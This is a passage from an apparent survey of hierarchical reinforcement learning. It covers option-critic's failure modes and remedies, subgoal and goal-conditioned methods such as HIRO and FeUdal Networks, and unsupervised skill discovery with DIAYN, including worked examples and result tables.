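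A penalty for switching options is easier to justify when switching causes a physical delay. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies option-critic to language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the experts do not all fit in a graphics processor's memory, loading new ones takes time. The paper treats each set of loaded experts as an option and penalizes the model for changing the set. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, this cut the switching rate from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Keeping 16 of the 32 experts in each layer loaded would reduce the memory needed by about 37%. The time saved is a measurable reason to prefer longer-lasting options, but each set of experts may not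 correspond to a skill that a person could name.

### Giving options something besides reward to aim for

Harutyunyan and colleagues train the termination function without reward. In their method, the Termination Critic, the internal policies still maximise reward, but each option learns to stop in a predictable place by minimising the *entropy* of its end state. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero if the option always ends in the same state, and it grows as the number of possible end states increases and their probabilities become more equal. The researchers reason that abstractions are useful because they compress information, and that an option that always ends in the same place is easy to describe and to plan with.

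To train the termination function, the agent learns a model of where each option will end from any given state. It uses this model as the critic, to estimate how much changing the probability of stopping in the current state would concentrate the option's endings elsewhere. In the four rooms, with a goal that moved among eight positions, the resulting options stopped in small, distinct regions. They learned faster than options with a deliberation cost and were more useful for planning. But an option that always ends in one state has equally low entropy whichever state that is, and in practice the method favours states that the agent visits often. Each option's target is also set independently, so the objective allows two options to end in the same place. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest adding a term for diversity but do not include one in their method.

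Kamat and Precup do reward diversity, and they measure it by what the options do. In each state, the agent compares the probabilities that two options assign to the available actions, and it receives a bonus that grows with the difference:

$$R' = (1-\tau)\,R + \tau\,R_{\text{bonus}}$$

R is the task reward and τ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus directly targets behavioural overlap, and it improved on plain option-critic in several simulated control tasks. But it did not prevent collapse, because the old termination rule still allowed one option to take over. Kamat and Precup therefore also trained the options to stop in states where the available options differ more than usual, so that the selection policy chooses where its choice matters most. The difference is measured relative to other recently visited states, so options can't meet this criterion by stopping everywhere.

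With both changes, the two options in the walking and running tasks stayed in use, and the agents outperformed both option-critic and PPO, a standard method without options. When the goal changed in the four rooms, they recovered almost 70 steps better than option-critic. Training needed more data as the number of options grew, since the agent had to keep all of them useful. In principle, the bonus can also reward one of the options for making a different move in a cell where only one move makes progress, so the designer must set τ low enough that this does not matter.

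A fourth remedy limits where options run. Bacon and colleagues had dropped initiation sets because a state is either in a set or out of it, which makes the set hard to learn by gradient. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) replaces the set with an *interest function* I_o(s), which can take any positive value. The probability of picking option o in state s is then proportional to I_o(s) times the probability the selection policy gave it. If the selection policy gives two options equal probability and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the first one 90% of the time. An option that runs mostly in one region gets most of its training there, so it specializes in that region.

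In the four rooms, Khetarpal and colleagues fixed the selection policy in advance and let the agent learn everything else. Over 70 runs, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic agents, and their four options specialised in different parts of the grid. In another test, a simulated cheetah earned reward first for running forward and then for running backward. With interest functions, one option kept running forward while the other learned to run backward, whereas both options in plain option-critic ended up running backward and the agent lost the ability to run forward. Interest functions were not designed to address the two collapses and only partly prevented them. The agent also learns interest functions from return, and as argued earlier, specialisation is one of several arrangements that can earn the same return.

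### What happens when every option stops after one step

Adding options to an option-critic agent gives it more behaviours that can last for many steps, but also more separate policies to train, and it leaves more of the decisions to the selection policy. Liu and Jing investigated which of these changes explains why agents with more options perform better.

Liu and Jing used a version of the four rooms with 103 cells besides the goal and trained agents with one, two, four or eight options for 1,000 episodes. The agents faced five sets of movement rules. In one, every move succeeded. In the others, the agent slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2. Some agents received a reward only at the goal, and others received a reward of −1 for every step. Liu and Jing repeated each configuration with 350 random seeds and matched the seeds across the conditions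 they compared. In most of the tests, they then froze the trained agent, turned off exploration inside its options and calculated the exact average number of steps it would need to reach the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. This calculation avoids sampling error from test episodes.

The first comparison removed lasting behaviour completely. Liu and Jing set the termination function to 1 everywhere, so that the agent chose an option afresh at every step. If long-lasting skills were responsible for the improvement, it should have disappeared. In the version with a cost per step, it hardly changed:

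| Number of options | Steps with learned termination | Steps with forced termination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. When the only reward was at the goal, measurements taken during training did show differences, but their direction depended on the number of options. Agents with learned termination needed 12% to 24% fewer steps with two options, about the same number with four, and 11% to 37% more with eight.

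Liu and Jing give a theoretical explanation for this pattern. If the selection policy and the termination rule use the same value estimates, and the selection policy always picks the highest, then the rule ends every option at every step, and learning the rule achieves nothing. If the selection policy also explores, the rule can block that exploration. In one of their examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the agent's first two tries of the good option both give 0. When the selection policy later picks the good option again to explore, the termination rule keeps the bad option running because its estimated value is higher, 1/2 compared with 0. The agent therefore never corrects its estimate of the good option, and it loses an average of 1/4 per step for as long as it runs. With forced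 termination, the expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The interruption theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes correct values and a fixed selection policy, and a learning agent has neither. Staying with the running option can also help. Liu and Jing give an example where that option is already the best one, so further exploration would be a waste. An agent with eight options has more to explore than an agent with two, which fits the reversal in their measurements.

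### States stuck on a wrong action

After ruling out lasting behaviour, Liu and Jing examined the individual options and found that most of them were broken in most cells. The original settings multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects an internal policy's preferences. If an option starts with equal probabilities for four moves, a single advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of the move just tried above 70%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. After that, the option almost never tries another move in that cell, and the update for the chosen move shrinks to almost nothing. Value estimates are close to arbitrary early in training, so the move the option settles on is too. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*.

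They test for it state by state. In a small gridworld it is possible to list every move that brings the agent closer to the goal from each cell. An option fails in a cell if its preferred move isn't on that list. For a set of options, each cell then falls into one of three groups: every option fails there, at least one works but the selection policy prefers one that fails, or the selection policy prefers one that works. The following results are for agents that paid a cost for each step and jumped to a random cell half the time. The last percentage column follows from the other two:

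| Number of options | Every option fails | One works, but a failing one is preferred | A working option is preferred | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

The average option failed in about 59% of cells whether it was the only option or one of eight. The options failed in different cells, though, so with eight of them, at least one nearly always worked.

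The selection policy made poor use of the options. With eight options, it preferred a failing option in 42.7% of cells even though a working one was available. In one representative run, the number of cells where every option failed fell from 62 to zero, but in four out of five of those 62 cells the selection policy then preferred an option that failed. Performance still improved a great deal, probably because the selection policy picks an option at random a tenth of the time. These random picks eventually free the agent from a cell where at least one option works, but not from a cell where all of them fail. In such an agent, the selection policy's preference for an option is weak evidence that the option suits the state.

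Liu and Jing also calculate how many fully independent options would all fail together as often as the learned ones do. Eight options would all fail together in 1.5% of cells if they failed independently, and in 59% if they were identical. The eight learned options all failed together in 3.9% of cells, which makes them equivalent to 6.2 independent options. Sets of two and four were equivalent to 1.92 and 3.55. Liu and Jing say that a set of K options is worth roughly K/2 independent ones, but 6.2 out of 8 is well above half. Their description fits better in their runs with a reward only at the goal, where eight options were equivalent to 4.14 independent ones.

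### Repairing a single option

If the options are broken because they stopped trying new moves, making them explore should fix them. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied each one exactly, and continued training both copies. One copy carried on as before. The other took a random move 10% of the time while its options ran. Both then faced the same test with no random moves. These agents received a reward only at the goal, and the figures are averages over the five sets of movement rules:

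| Number of options | Steps without exploration inside options | Steps with exploration inside options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

The single option improved with all 350 seeds, and at least half of the gain came within the first ten episodes. Once repaired, it did about as well as eight unrepaired options. Agents with eight options had little left to repair, and exploration made them slightly worse.

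Once the options worked, having more of them made performance worse. Among agents that received a penalty for each step, selected an option at every step and explored within their options throughout training, those with one option needed 36.5 steps and those with eight needed 85.0. Eight options split the same amount of experience, so each learns less, and the selection policy has to distinguish between eight policies.

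The extreme original settings are only part of the explanation. Liu and Jing also trained neural-network agents in two continuous versions of the rooms, one with settings that make an option much slower to settle on a move. With a single option and no added exploration, these agents needed 977 and 970 steps, close to the limit of 1,000. Adding random moves reduced this to 299 and 250 steps, and a standard bonus for keeping the policy varied reduced it to 207 and 156.

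These results also cast doubt on the original comparison with agents that had no options. In the experiment by Bacon and colleagues, one of those agents chose its moves in the same way and with the same extreme setting for turning preferences into probabilities. It had only one policy, with no others to fall back on, so it may have suffered from the same fault. If it did, that fault would explain part of option-critic's advantage over it.

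### How far the finding extends

Liu and Jing's evidence comes from one algorithm in small versions of one environment. Their test needs a list of acceptable moves in every state, which is available only when someone can solve the task exactly. In a larger task, a researcher would have to estimate that list, and any errors would affect the results. Their neural-network experiments support the finding about exploration, but they are too noisy to show whether learned termination helps. The goal never moved, so the experiments do not retest the faster recovery that Bacon and colleagues reported.

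Johnson and Weitzenfeld got a different result on termination. In their robot maze, agents with learned termination converged after about 118,000 training steps, compared with 173,000 for agents that had to choose again at every step, and both found equally short paths. Their agents used a margin of 0.01, so the termination function was not trained purely on return. The size of the difference is also hard to judge, because what appears to be the same learned-termination set-up averaged between 113,000 and 175,000 steps in their other experiments on that maze.

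Liu and Jing's theoretical results apply only to termination functions that maximise return. A deliberation cost changes that objective, and the Termination Critic replaces it. Liu and Jing regard such remedies as stopgaps for a fault in the original objective, but they did not test them and leave open whether either improves performance.

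## Skills trained to reach subgoals

The remedies in the previous section start from the task reward and add something to keep the options different from each other. An older approach, which Sutton and colleagues outlined in the 1999 paper that introduced options, gives each option its own objective. The designer picks a set of states G and gives each of them a *subgoal value* g(s), which measures how desirable it is for the option to stop there. The option stops as soon as it enters G and nowhere else. Its internal policy maximises the discounted reward collected on the way plus the discounted subgoal value of the state where the option stops.

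An agent can learn such a policy with ordinary Q-learning over primitive actions. Only the update for a move into G is different:

$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, g(s') - Q_g(s,a)\right]$$

For a move that ends outside G, the best action value in s′ takes the place of g(s′).

Sutton and colleagues used this method to learn the eight hallway options that they had previously written by hand. For each option, the target hallway had a subgoal value of 1, and every other cell outside the option's room had a value of 0. Although the agent moved at random, with no task or rewards, its estimates approached the correct values.

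Giving each option its own subgoal removes one cause of duplicate options. Option-critic trains on task reward alone, so two identical options can earn as much reward as two different ones. With separate subgoals, if the option for a room's right-hand hallway behaved like the option for its lower hallway, it would usually end where its own subgoal value is 0. Somebody still has to choose the subgoals, and Sutton and colleagues left open where they should come from.

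### Where subgoals come from

The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list several answers that researchers gave in the following years. A useful subgoal might be a state that the agent visits often, one that it visits often only on successful runs, one where an important variable changes, or one that lies between two densely connected regions. States of the last kind are called *bottlenecks*, such as the hallways in the four rooms. In a graph with a point for each cell and a line for each possible move, the points within a room are densely connected, but only a couple of lines through a hallway join one room to the next. An algorithm can find bottlenecks by searching for places where cutting a few lines splits the graph in two.

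An agent can find the same states without a map by comparing successful and unsuccessful runs. It visits its starting cell on every run, so visits to that cell don't distinguish success from failure, but it must pass through a hallway to reach a goal in another room. Neither method helps much in a space with no narrow places.

*Spectral* methods don't need bottlenecks. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, describe them as using the graph Laplacian to find the principal directions of the state space. The Laplacian is a matrix with each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two states are neighbours. For a corridor of three cells it is:

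$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors, the vectors that the matrix only rescales, assign a number to every cell. Apart from the one that gives all cells the same number, the eigenvector that changes most gradually along the corridor is (1, 0, −1). A skill rewarded for each increase in this number walks to the first cell and stops there. Reversing the signs gives a skill that walks to the other end. In the four rooms, the eigenvectors that change most gradually separate whole rooms from one another, so the skills that follow them carry the agent a long way.

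In *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, Konidaris and Barto build skills backward from the end of the task. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the final goal, along with the region from which that skill usually succeeds. This region becomes the subgoal of a second skill, whose own starting region becomes the subgoal of a third, and so on until the chain reaches the agent's starting point. They report that this improved performance on a difficult task with continuous states.

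A chain works only if each skill ends inside the region where the next can start. The hallway options meet this condition because a hallway belongs to the initiation set of the option that crosses the next room. It also helps if the regions where skills can run overlap widely. An agent that stops slightly off target can then still continue, and one that may interrupt its skills can switch early, as the agent with landmark options did when it cut corners. Two skills that can start in the same state may make quite different moves there, so this overlap is not evidence that one of them is redundant.

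### Selection policies that output goals

The methods above find subgoals one at a time and build an option for each. In a *goal-conditioned hierarchy*, all skills share one lower-level policy, which takes a goal as an extra input, so the goal is the skill variable. The task reward trains the selection policy to output goals, and a separate reward trains the lower-level policy to reach them.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called their version h-DQN. One of their tests used a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It then receives a reward of 1 if it has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise, but each attempt to move right takes it left half the time. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent learned to go straight to the first state and collect 0.01. With h-DQN, which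 could make any state its goal, it learned to aim for the fourth, fifth or sixth state and received an average reward of about 0.13.

Kulkarni and colleagues' harder test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb down ladders and cross a room to fetch a key before scoring anything. DQN scored 0. The h-DQN agent learned to fetch the key and open a door, which is worth 400 points. Its goals were statements about objects, such as "the player reaches the key", and they came from an object detector the researchers had built for the game. A person could read each goal mostly because the researchers had chosen the terms used to state it.

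FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) introduced in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do without the detector. The selection policy, or Manager, learns its own numerical description of the state and outputs a direction in that space. The lower-level policy, or Worker, earns a reward for moving that way:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

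Here, s is the learned description of the state, g is the goal and c is 10 steps. The cosine is 1 if the agent has moved exactly in the direction of the goal set i steps ago, 0 if it has moved at right angles to that direction and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a Worker can shift the state in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and one direction can be useful in many places.

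They also kept the Manager's and Worker's training signals separate. They argue that training the Manager's output directly on the Worker's errors would have made the goals internal variables with no meaning of their own, and a version trained that way did significantly worse. To see what the Manager's goals referred to, they searched each run for the later frame that best matched each goal. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, many goals corresponded to the ladder and the key, roughly where Kulkarni and colleagues had placed theirs by hand. The Worker's behaviour was never purely a response to the goal, because the Worker also received the task reward. Removing that reward lowered performance.

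HIRO, from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, drops the learned description. Its goals are changes in the raw observations. For a simulated four-legged robot, a goal specifies how far the body should move and how every joint should turn within the next c steps. The reward is the negative of the remaining distance:

$$r_t = -\left\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \right\rVert$$

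HIRO's goals are changes in position, so a robot at position 2 with a goal of +3 should reach 5. Once it has moved to 2.5, the remaining goal is +2.5. The lower-level policy gets useful feedback from its first step, before either level has learned anything about the task. HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block aside and 66% at one that required using a block as a bridge. When Nachum and colleagues replaced its goals with learned ones in the style of FeUdal Networks, it failed every attempt at all three. However, they had to reconstruct that design without the original code, and their robot's observations were short lists of positions, which suit raw goals much better than pixels would.

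### The same goal, a different behaviour

HIRO trains both levels at once and reuses old experience, so the selection policy can learn from outdated records. For each decision by the selection policy, the agent records the starting state, the goal, the reward collected and the state c steps later. Suppose that early in training the goal is 5 metres forward and the robot moves only 1 metre. After more practice, the robot may cover the full distance when given the same goal, but a selection policy that learns from the old record will undervalue that goal.

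HIRO's answer is to *relabel* the record with a different goal. It looks for the goal that would make the current lower-level policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. If the policy would now make those stumbling movements when its goal is 1 metre, the record becomes "goal 1 metre, progress 1 metre", which is true of the robot as it is now. HIRO scores each candidate goal g̃ by how closely the policy's present actions match the old ones:

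$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \left\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \right\rVert^2$$

In this formula, aᵢ is the recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current lower-level policy would take in the same state. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals near that change.

Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two that involved moving blocks. Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by training the lower-level policy for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needs new movements as it reaches new places. But the frozen version beat relabelling on a simple apple-gathering task, and they concluded that their correction was still imperfect.

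*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) identifies one problem with relabelling, which is that it compares actions in the states that the old policy visited. The current policy won't reproduce the first action exactly, so it may never reach the second recorded state, and the mismatch grows with each step. Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, still call the changing lower level a core challenge and say that many methods now train the two levels separately because of it.

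Relabelling also doesn't help someone reading a log of the agent's goals. The log contains the goals as the selection policy issued them. The reader would need the lower-level policy from a given week of training to know what "5 metres forward" led to that week.

### Goals that specify too much

A goal that describes the whole state includes details that have nothing to do with its purpose. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door in a room that also contains a lamp. The lamp doesn't affect the task. On some runs it happens to be on when the agent succeeds, and on others it is off. If the agent turns each success into a goal, it ends up with these:

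| Purpose | Goals that describe the whole state | Goal that describes the relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Get the key | Key held, door closed, lamp on | Key held |
| | Key held, door closed, lamp off | |
| Open the door | Key held, door open, lamp on | Door open |
| | Key held, door open, lamp off | |

The agent now has four skills for two purposes. The two skills for reaching the key overlap in behaviour because they make the same moves towards it, and all four goals share an irrelevant detail, the state of the lamp. Someone watching the selection policy would see it use one door skill in the evening and another during the day, and might conclude that the lamp matters. A skill may include a pointless trip to the switch if the agent can work the lamp. If the agent can't, the skill counts as a failure whenever the lamp is in the wrong state, even if the door is open. Each additional lamp doubles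 the number of goals, so with ten lamps each purpose has 1,024 versions.

A goal-conditioned policy stores all these versions in one network, but it still has to learn that they call for the same behaviour. Daval and colleagues tested this in five rooms that differ only in their coordinates. They trained HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns from recorded data, to reach goals in one room. It failed in the other four, although the same moves would have worked. They then added an encoder, trained on recordings from all five rooms, that gives state-goal pairs similar representations if similar sequences of actions lead from the state to the goal. With the encoder, the agent solved every room. In a larger test with four training rooms and sixteen new ones, it solved twelve of the new rooms, compared with eight for HIQL alone.

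Bagaria and colleagues argue that nearly all methods for discovering options rely on what they call *state-reaching*, in which a skill's goal is to recreate every aspect of an earlier state. Some researchers avoid this by choosing the relevant variables by hand, such as the agent's position in a maze. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, the agent instead works out which features a goal should include.

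When the agent reaches a state whose novelty is at least one standard deviation above the running average, it compares that state with dull ones from around the same time. In the room with the lamp, suppose that the first time the agent holds the key, the lamp is on and the state has a novelty of 0.8. In the dull state, the key was on the floor, the lamp was off and the novelty was 0.2. The agent changes the novel state's features one at a time to match the dull state. Switching the lamp off lowers the novelty only to 0.78, while putting the key back on the floor lowers it to 0.25. Bagaria and colleagues keep a feature if changing it lowers the novelty by more than 0.1, so they keep only the key. The new option ends, and earns its reward, in any state where the key looks the same as it did in the novel state.

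Changing one feature at a time works if the features contribute independently. In Montezuma's Revenge they often don't, so Bagaria and colleagues approximate *Shapley values*, which measure how much a feature adds on average over every order in which the features could be added. Before this, a pretrained image model divides the screen into objects.

The selection policy favours options that have led to task reward or that end in states worth exploring further. When an option reaches its subgoal, a separate policy takes over, explores from there and may find the next novel state.

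Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on three tasks that it had to learn from images and few rewards: a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, and Montezuma's Revenge. They also trained an otherwise identical agent whose goals had to match the entire image. Over five runs per task, the agent with selective goals finished with the best average score on all three. The whole-image agent did better than a non-hierarchical novelty-seeking agent on the first task but worse on the other two.

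An agent that reaches its subgoals more often also explores more, so it may simply have discovered better subgoals. To rule this out, Bagaria and colleagues gave both agents the same fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. The whole-image agent still scored 0, while the other reached about 1,100. This is good evidence that the content of the goals matters. However, the whole-image test allowed almost no difference in any pixel, so a method that accepts roughly similar images would be a stronger baseline.

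The repair is also incomplete because it keeps features that explain novelty, which can differ from the features that matter. If the lamp had never been on before, it would have contributed to the novelty and stayed in the goal. Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where one subgoal required picking up a key with exactly one life left. Others depended on enemies whose movement the agent couldn't control. The agent ended up with around 200 options in that game, even though it discarded a candidate subgoal if it had met an existing one within a few steps of the candidate.

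Less specific goals also share more states. "Key held" and "door open" are both true when the agent has opened the door and still holds the key, whereas no state can match two different goals that each specify the whole state. Dropping irrelevant details therefore increases this form of overlap while removing another. The added overlap is often harmless, because the two goals still have different purposes and a state that satisfies both may be a good place to start the next skill.

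### How much of the benefit is exploration

Discovering subgoals is useful only if hierarchy itself helps. Nachum and colleagues investigated this in 2019, when hierarchical agents could solve four tasks on which non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. In these tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, clear a block out of its way, or push a small block to a target, in the open or in a maze. The researchers wanted to know whether hierarchy made learning easier or just produced better experience to learn from.

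They first separated two settings that are normally the same: the number of steps that each training example for the selection policy covers, and the number of steps the agent keeps a goal while it collects data. Both were 10 by default, and neither accounted for the gap. The first mattered mainly in two tasks, where it only had to be more than 1. Keeping goals for longer helped somewhat in three of the four tasks, but even an agent that picked a new goal at every step often made some progress.

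Next, they trained a non-hierarchical "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. If choosing among goals were easier to learn than choosing among joint movements, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as it learned from rewards summed over three steps. An ordinary agent that summed rewards the same way but learned only from its own experience still failed, so the hierarchical agent's experience was essential.

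The final test used two methods that removed the hierarchy from data collection too. The first alternated between a policy that pursued the task and another that walked to random goals. The second trained five ordinary policies on the task and picked one at random every few steps. Neither had a learned selection policy, yet each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. The first fell short in the block-pushing maze, and the second in the task with the block in the way. Both methods, like HIRO, did better when their policies had separate networks, so some of hierarchy's advantage may come from using separate networks.

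Exploration thus explained most of the gain on these tasks. But the designers had restricted every goal to the robot's horizontal position, which kept irrelevant details from causing problems. The agents also learned only one task at a time, and Nachum and colleagues note that they did not test whether skills transfer to other tasks.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from a much larger experiment, which trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack for 40 billion steps. Earlier hierarchical agents for the game chose one of several reward functions at a time, such as one that rewards finding food or gaining experience. In the new method, the selection policy chooses a mixture of reward functions, and a shared lower-level policy pursues that mixture. The method learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, but it overtook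 them after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest return.

Matthews and colleagues varied the selection policy's discount rate to test whether the policy helped the agent account for more distant rewards. A rate of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away, while 0.9995 extends this to several thousand. Changing the rate made little difference to the hierarchical agent, which outperformed a non-hierarchical agent with a rate of 0.9995 even when its own rate was near 0.99. But adding reward functions generally improved the hierarchical agent's performance. Matthews and colleagues infer that its advantage comes from trying more varied behaviour.

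Their evidence is less direct than the evidence from the shadow agent. The lower-level policy kept a discount rate of 0.999, so the agent as a whole could still take fairly distant rewards into account. The non-hierarchical agent received some of the same rewards in the form of fixed bonuses, but testing all 81 combinations of bonuses would have been impractical, so a better combination may exist.

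The agent built by Bagaria and colleagues also beat a non-hierarchical agent that was rewarded for seeking novelty, so a novelty bonus alone was not enough to match it. Its advantage could still come from better exploration, because it first travels to a promising subgoal and then explores from there, which the simpler agent did not do. A shadow agent trained on its experience would help to settle this, but they did not include one.

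Exploration can't be the whole explanation in every setting, because Park and colleagues found that shortening the horizon can help even agents that don't explore. Shortening it could help less in the 2019 tasks, where adding up rewards over three steps was enough.

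## Skills learned without a task reward

An agent can learn skills before it has a task or any subgoals, by making the skills different from one another. Most such methods measure the difference by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an observer who sees only the agent's state can tell which skill is running, the mutual information between skills and states is high.

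### How DIAYN works

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the standard example of learning skills without a task reward. The agent draws a skill z uniformly at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. A classifier estimates the probability of each skill from each state the agent visits. The classifier learns to predict the skill, while the policy earns reward for visiting states from which the classifier predicts it correctly.

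The reward follows from the definition of mutual information. Before anyone sees the state, the uncertainty about the skill is the entropy H(Z). Afterwards it is H(Z | S), and the mutual information is the difference:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = E\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z, and p(z | s) is the probability that z is running, given that the agent is in state s. Computing p(z | s) exactly would require adding up over all states and skills, so DIAYN uses the classifier's estimate q(z | s) instead. On average, log q(z | s) can't exceed log p(z | s), so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it is exact if the classifier is perfect. The quantity inside the average becomes the reward for each step:

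$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = −0.105 + 1.386, or about 1.28. A classifier that guesses at chance gives a reward of 0, and one that gives the correct skill a probability of 0.05 gives −1.61. The maximum reward per step is ln 4, about 1.39.

Although the term log p(z) is the same for every skill, it affects what the agent learns. Without it, even the 90% guess would give a reward of −0.105, so the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

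DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. To remain recognisable while acting randomly, a skill has to stay well away from the states that other skills visit, or it will enter them by chance. The classifier uses only states because some differences in action have no visible effect, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move.

DIAYN draws its skills with fixed, equal probabilities, which prevents the collapse described earlier in which one option takes over. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned these probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it drew the most distinctive skills more often, so those skills improved further, and it soon used only a handful. DIAYN kept training all of its skills. With DIAYN, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over.

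Eysenbach and colleagues derived the optimal skills for a simple gridworld. The skills split the cells evenly, and each moves randomly within its own share. Random moves near a border between shares risk crossing it, so the reward for randomness favours short borders, which often fall at bottlenecks. DIAYN can therefore identify bottlenecks such as the hallways in the four rooms without searching for them.

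The skills can still overlap in behaviour. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. The classifier could not tell the skills apart in the hallway, but every skill went down it because the reward available in the room made up for this. Knowing which skill was running would therefore not help an observer predict the agent's behaviour in the hallway.

After the skills are trained, a selection policy learns to use them for a task. In two of the tests, it chose a new skill every 10 steps to get the cheetah over hurdles, and every 100 steps to guide a four-legged robot through five waypoints in order. It outperformed three non-hierarchical methods on both tasks. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, training them to give different answers to a problem for different values of z. The paper relates mutual information to pass@k, the chance that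 at least one of k attempts is correct.

### Two switches

DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, which does not require each part of the skill variable to have a separate effect. Suppose an agent controls two switches and its skill variable has two bits. In one policy, each bit sets its own switch. In another, switch one is on when the bits differ, and switch two copies the second bit. Both policies give each of the four skills a different switch setting, so the skills are equally recognisable.

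| Skill variable | Switches under the first policy | Switches under the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | off, off | off, off |
| 01 | off, on | on, on |
| 10 | on, off | on, off |
| 11 | on, on | off, on |

The four settings are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the skill is 2 bits before anyone looks at the switches. Under either policy, each pattern of switches comes from exactly one setting, so seeing the pattern removes all the uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 2 bits for both policies, and a perfect classifier gives them the same reward.

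The second policy has entangled effects. Changing the second bit flips both switches, so an agent must change both bits to turn on only switch two. The reward for random actions doesn't favor the first policy, because the second is the same policy with its labels shuffled, and relabeling skills doesn't change an average over all of them. There are 24 ways to match the four settings to the four patterns. Each bit controls a single switch in only eight of them, but all 24 earn the same reward. An agent could happen to learn one of the eight because it is easier for its network to learn, but the objective doesn't favor it. Hu and colleagues change the objective by adding a penalty for side effects.

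Shuffled labels do little harm with two switches, since the selection policy can learn what each of the four settings does. Ten switches have 1,024 settings. If each bit has its own switch, the selection policy can treat the choice of setting as ten separate decisions, but with shuffled labels it may have to learn the settings one by one.

### Different without going far

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that skills can be distinguishable without being very diverse. A robot that learns to stand in four slightly different poses can receive as much reward as one that learns to walk in four directions, if the classifier recognises the skills equally well.

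Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, observed this in a simulated four-legged robot. They trained 100 skills at a time and varied what the classifier could see. They then ran each skill for 20 seconds and measured how much of the range of velocities and body tilts the skills covered:

| What the classifier sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
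| Velocity and rotation speed | 42.9% |
| The same, plus body tilt | 49.6% |
| The same, plus the leg joints | 22.2% |
| Three classifiers, one each for motion, tilt and joints | 58.7% |

The reward rose fastest when a single classifier observed the full state, but most of the resulting skills made the agent stand still in different poses. The coverage measure excludes the joints, so it gives no credit for differences in leg position, though few people would want many skills that differ only in how the agent stands.

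Using three classifiers helps because the reward is the average of their scores. With four skills, a pose that the joint classifier recognises with 90% confidence scores 1.28 on that classifier, but the average is only about 0.43 if the other two are at chance. For a higher reward, the skills must also differ in motion and tilt. The designers still had to decide how to group the observations.

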